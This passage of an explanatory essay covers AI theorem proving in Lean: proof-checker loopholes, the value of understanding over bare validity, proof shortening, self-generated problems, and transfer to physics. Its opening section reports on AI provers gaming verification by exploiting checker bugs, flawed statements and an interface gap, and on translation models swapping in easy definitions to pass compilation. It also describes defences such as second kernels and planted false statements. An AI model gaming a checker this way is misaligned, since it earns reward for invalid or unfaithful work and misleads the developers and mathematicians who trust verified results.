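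NanoProof's false successes got through a gap in its interface, and the 2% of Claude Opus 4.8's integer-sequence results that failed a recheck did so mainly because of defective statements. None came from kernel bugs, and neither case gives a general rate for gaming during training. As of December, Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. Even Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that his proof used a bug in nanoda that somebody had just reported, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Breitner's observation is reassuring about the agents people use, but he presumably can't see what happens in companies' training runs.

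Mistaken statements seem to be more common than kernel bugs, but they do less harm if the aim is to train a model to prove theorems. A valid proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof, which is why AlphaProof could learn from mistranslated problems. The model may learn to look for loopholes first, such as setting every variable to zero, which wastes effort but doesn't teach it invalid reasoning.

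The same mistakes are much more serious when a model is learning to *translate*. If the reward depends only on whether the code compiles, the model can earn it by replacing a difficult definition with an easy one. Meta's textbooks suggest that adding a second AI model to judge faithfulness may not be enough.

A developer can use the same protections as the people who checked the Riemann proof: keep the statement where the model can't change it, allow only the standard axioms, and run a second kernel. The second kernel should add little computation because it needs to check only the proofs that the first one accepts. The developer can also include some statements that are known to be false, as the Kernel Arena does. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it has a hole, and the developer can stop the training before the model learns to use it. No such test exists for whether a translation is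 faithful, so people still have to read at least a sample.

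## What does a proof checker leave unrewarded?

Even a bug-free proof checker gives a proof that 48,271 × 6,053 = 292,184,363 the same reward as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It tests whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving or whether anyone can learn from the argument. Lean also accepts a useless definition as readily as a useful one. A model trained only against Lean could therefore become very good at proving theorems without getting better at much else that mathematicians care about.

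### Understanding as the goal

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He compared counting theorems to printing the first 10,000 primes, as people often do when they first use a computer, and then realizing they didn't want the list. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge computer calculation to prove the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, their proof caused controversy. Thurston thought this was because people wanted a proof they could understand, and that it had little to do with doubts about the result.

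Thurston's example of understanding is the derivative, which can be seen as the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving point, or what a curve looks like under a stronger and stronger microscope. A mathematician who knows several of these pictures can choose whichever suits the problem. Thurston observed that the differences between them start to disappear when translated into precise formal definitions. Lean needs only one definition, and it accepts a valid proof regardless of which picture, if any, led to it.

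In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede apply this objection to AI by separating two notions of proof. A logical proof is one a machine can check step by step. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and reuse. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². One proof adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² to get (n + 1)². Another arranges 1 + 3 + 5 + … dots in L-shaped layers around a growing square, which shows why the total is a square. Lean accepts the first proof, so an AI rewarded only for passing Lean's check gets no extra reward for finding the second.

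For most of history, nobody could write a very complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce the proof without the understanding. De Toffoli and Duede therefore say that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof gave mathematicians an answer, but not yet a solution. They consider it at least as serious a failure when an inspiring argument doesn't establish that the theorem is true.

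After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, De Toffoli and Duede added in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a person who follows a proof has a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on anyone else's word. The Lean proof is 17 million lines long, so readers have to rely on the programs that checked it. Those programs give very good grounds for believing the theorem, so "empty" is too strong, but readers still don't learn why it is true.

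Whether an unexplained proof "solves" a problem depends partly on what the word means. Terence Tao raised a more practical worry on 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, that an AI solution might contaminate the problem as a source of further advances. Knowing whether a flow can break down would change little for weather forecasters, whose simulations already work and have well-known limits. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might invent to solve it. If a model supplies an answer that nobody absorbs, people have one less reason to develop those methods and may never do so.

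As a young man, Thurston proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that within a couple of years mathematicians were advising each other to stay away, and the field emptied out. He thought this happened because his papers were hard to read and newcomers saw little credit left to earn, not because he had exhausted the subject. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent about 1,200 people notes that tried to convey how he thought, and groups around the world ran seminars on them. This is one man's account of two different fields, but it suggests that a quick solution does less harm if somebody explains it well.

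In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) describes open problems as invitations to work on something promising. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving a problem he had attempted for years, but he still gained from it because her ideas opened up new work for him. He thinks current AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may contain new ideas, but he finds many of the proofs full of unnecessary calculations and very unpleasant to read.

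Not every mathematician puts understanding first. Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, says that what matters to him is mathematics' consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilization. A proof checker serves that goal directly. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how scholars use Thurston's essay, warns against generalizing from a famous mathematician's words, since surveys and other evidence show that mathematicians disagree and change their minds. Thurston's essay can't establish the purpose of all mathematics, but it identifies a goal, understanding, that many mathematicians share and that Lean doesn't measure.

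### Can the explanation come later?

People can still study and explain a proof after Lean has accepted it, and knowing that the proof is correct makes the effort less risky. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster and Alpöge began rewriting their verified argument on the Euler equations for other researchers. *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) cites another example, Tao's "digestion" of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample, which he published in July.

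It is hard to find enough people to explain new proofs. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton call OpenAI's October release of 722 papers an act of industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis had argued that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people read, criticize and reuse it, which takes scarce human attention. If each paper took one mathematician a month to explain, the whole release would take about 60 years. "Pollution" may still be too harsh, because nobody has to read all 722 papers, but readers do have to find the good ones.

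Mathematicians also have little incentive to write explanations. Cohn points out that they get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making it, even if they understand it better than the discoverer did. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* reports that Tao calls this an incentive gap. He would judge a proof by whether somebody "can give a talk about it and take questions". In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) wants universities to credit new, well-motivated explanations as they have credited proofs of open problems.

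Such changes would reward people, but training a model requires a score within hours. Another model could play the audience at Tao's imagined talk and ask questions, though it would have the weaknesses of any AI grader. It might also accept an explanation that a human audience couldn't follow.

A result's place in the wider subject takes even longer to judge. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), Tao argued that engineers and physicists won't search through the latest research papers for useful mathematics, so it has to reach the textbooks. That happens too late to serve as a reward for training current models. Plus magazine reports that Tao considers this last stage the most valuable part of the process and the least suited to optimization by AI.

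### Rewarding shorter proofs

A computer can easily measure a proof's length, though it can't measure understanding. Provers rewarded only for correctness often write very long proofs. Seed-Prover's Lean proof of the first problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad has 4,357 lines and about 16 times as many characters as the informal version. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to shorten such proofs, using no human examples.

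The researchers trained a model by expert iteration, starting with 145,000 machine-written proofs. For each proof, the model wrote four attempts at a shorter one, and Lean rejected those that no longer proved the theorem. The model then trained on the best attempts that cut the length by at least a fifth, and the next round started from the shortened proofs.

Gu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning. If x is the original proof, y the new one, and |x| and |y| their lengths in Lean tokens, the reward is

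R = (|x| − |y|) / |x|

when y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise. Cutting a 100-token proof to 60 tokens earns 0.4. Cutting it to 20 tokens by leaving out a necessary step earns nothing, because Lean rejects the result.

The table shows how much each model shortened an average proof, using 194 proofs of MiniF2F problems and 75 of PutnamBench problems. With 32 attempts, only the shortest valid result counts.

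| Model | MiniF2F, 1 attempt | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | PutnamBench, 1 attempt | PutnamBench, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 18.0% |
| ProofOptimizer, expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| ProofOptimizer, reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results from a single attempt, but it also made the attempts more alike, so extra tries helped less. For their final results, Gu and colleagues used the expert-iteration model and fed its shortest proof back to it eight times. This reduced the average MiniF2F proof from 334 tokens to 75 and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811. The average reduction per proof was 87.9% on MiniF2F and 57.2% on PutnamBench, larger than the falls in average length because the longest proofs shrank least. One Putnam proof went from 1,097 tokens to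 76. With many more attempts, the model shortened Seed-Prover's four Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%.

Shorter proofs also seem to be slightly better training material. In what they call a preliminary experiment, Gu and colleagues trained one model on original proofs and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems. The second model scored about two percentage points higher on MiniF2F.

ProofOptimizer shows that a checker can help reward brevity as well as validity, but length is a crude measure of clarity. Some of the shortened proofs ran much more slowly because the model had replaced an argument with a brute-force check of every case, which is brief to write but explains little. When Gu and colleagues selected proofs by computing effort instead of length, none ran more slowly than the original. The difference between short and readable is even clearer in the Lean proof of the Riemann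 hypothesis by Luke Sernau and his colleagues, whose readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one.

### Can a system choose its own problems?

Training on shorter proofs still requires somebody to supply the theorems. A program can easily generate new statements, but it has to discard many of them. To build their training set, Gu and colleagues broke proof outlines into 518,000 statements. They discarded about 211,000 as trivial because an automatic tactic proved them. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of the rest, so only 28% of the original statements were useful for training. The other 162,000 were false or too hard for it.

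In *STP* (2025), Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma made difficulty part of the training. A single language model acts as both a conjecturer, which writes new statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them in Lean. The prover trains on its successful proofs, and the conjecturer trains on its earlier statements that the prover could only just prove.

Suppose the prover makes 32 attempts at each of three statements. It succeeds every time on the first, twice on the second and never on the third. The first statement is too easy and the third may be false, so only the second is a good example for the conjecturer. As the prover improves, the conjecturer has to write harder statements to stay in the useful range. This gives the prover something like the equally strong opponent AlphaZero had in Go. Expert iteration had proved 13.2% of LeanWorkbook, a big collection of competition-style problems, and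 STP proved about twice that share.

Selecting for difficulty doesn't ensure that a statement is interesting, as Straznickas warned when Lean users discussed a similar scheme in 2021. STP's conjecturer starts from existing theorems, which keeps it near mathematics that people have already found worthwhile but also makes it less likely to open up a new subject.

*The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* suggests that a better measure of a theorem's value is whether it shortens other proofs. The essay compares mathematics to a library of computer code, in which a good function saves work in many later programs. Most true statements are more like the sum of two random large numbers, which hardly anyone will need again.

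Lean could help turn this into a reward. Let a system prove a new theorem T, add it to the library, and then try to shorten existing proofs by citing it. If those proofs go from lengths a₁, a₂, … to b₁, b₂, …, and the proof of T itself has length c, the saving is

(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂) + … − c.

A lemma with a 200-token proof that saves 30 tokens in each of 50 other proofs would earn 1,300. A random sum would earn less than zero. The weakness of this reward is that it counts only proofs people already have. The essay stresses that some mathematics becomes useful much later, for problems nobody had imagined. Human taste may partly reflect generations of experience with which kinds of theorems later become useful.

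Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a possible test by the mathematician Peter Sarnak. It asks a prover to settle the Ramanujan conjecture from its elementary statement, without any outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the product

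x · (1 − x)²⁴ · (1 − x²)²⁴ · (1 − x³)²⁴ · … = x − 24x² + 252x³ − …

and says that for every prime p, the coefficient of xᵖ lies between −2p^(11/2) and 2p^(11/2). For p = 2 the limits are about ±90.5, and the coefficient is −24. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in 1974 with the help of a large body of new algebraic geometry. A system that knew none of this would probably have to invent useful concepts of its own. Lean would only have to check the final proof, so the test measures a little of what Thurston cared about without needing a human judge.

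### Does progress spread to fields without a checker?

Most questions outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean. After OpenAI's ten results in August, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, warned that they didn't demonstrate general scientific reasoning. *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* (Harvey, 2026) summarizes his argument that mathematics gives right-or-wrong feedback and endless artificial practice, while cancer research, military strategy and most everyday decisions don't. A cancer drug trial, for example, can take years and still leave doubt about whether the drug works.

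Progress in mathematics could spread to other subjects in two ways. Developers might reuse the training methods, as OpenAI says it did with the reinforcement learning behind its Olympiad gold, or the skill a model gains from mathematics might carry over. Reusing the methods doesn't require any skill to carry over, but the methods have to work with less reliable feedback.

The best recent evidence about skill comes from theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. A world expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. One problem asks how fast hypothetical particles called axions turn into light inside a material, and another concerns the flow of a fluid over a flat plate. Five AI agents tried all the problems without hints, first with web search and then without it.

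| Agent's main model | Correct with web search, out of 50 | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's run with web search cost $116, or about $2.33 per problem. It failed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation whose solution is a given curve, and no other agent solved that one either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions.

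This result doesn't refute Marcus's argument, because physics calculations also have right-or-wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues made sure that a program could check them. For example, the original axion question called for a general formula, so they specified the particle's mass, speed and other quantities until the answer was a pair of numbers. A developer could train a model directly on problems like this. High scores show that AI's abilities extend beyond pure mathematics, but not that they extend beyond fields with checkable answers.

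The scores also don't show that training on mathematics caused the success. The models had learned a lot of physics too. They did almost as well without web search, even on problems that relied on formulas from particular papers, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models had memorized large parts of the literature. Differences in general ability, coding skill and the software around each model could also have affected the scores. To isolate the effect of mathematics, a developer would have to train one copy of a model on extra mathematics and another on the same amount of other material, with no extra physics for either.

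Skill at proving theorems may not carry over to other problems. As part of Eureka, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash proved nearly all of PutnamBench, but it solved only about half of the physics problems. The two tests differ in difficulty, and Eureka had Lean's feedback, so the gap doesn't measure how well the skill transfers. Even within mathematics, the early gains that OpenAI's 2022 prover made on library theorems hardly carried over to competition problems.

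Before there is an answer to check, physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions to ask, and turn those questions into calculations. Chandra and colleagues observed that agents asked for new problems concentrated on details that a person might find uninteresting. When a problem was too hard, the agents were poor at switching to an easier one that was just as interesting. By October 2026, autonomous agents had solved famous problems in mathematics but had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. That fits Marcus's argument. However, Chandra and colleagues describe their observations about taste as impressions they couldn't quantify, and they accept that other researchers may have had different experiences.
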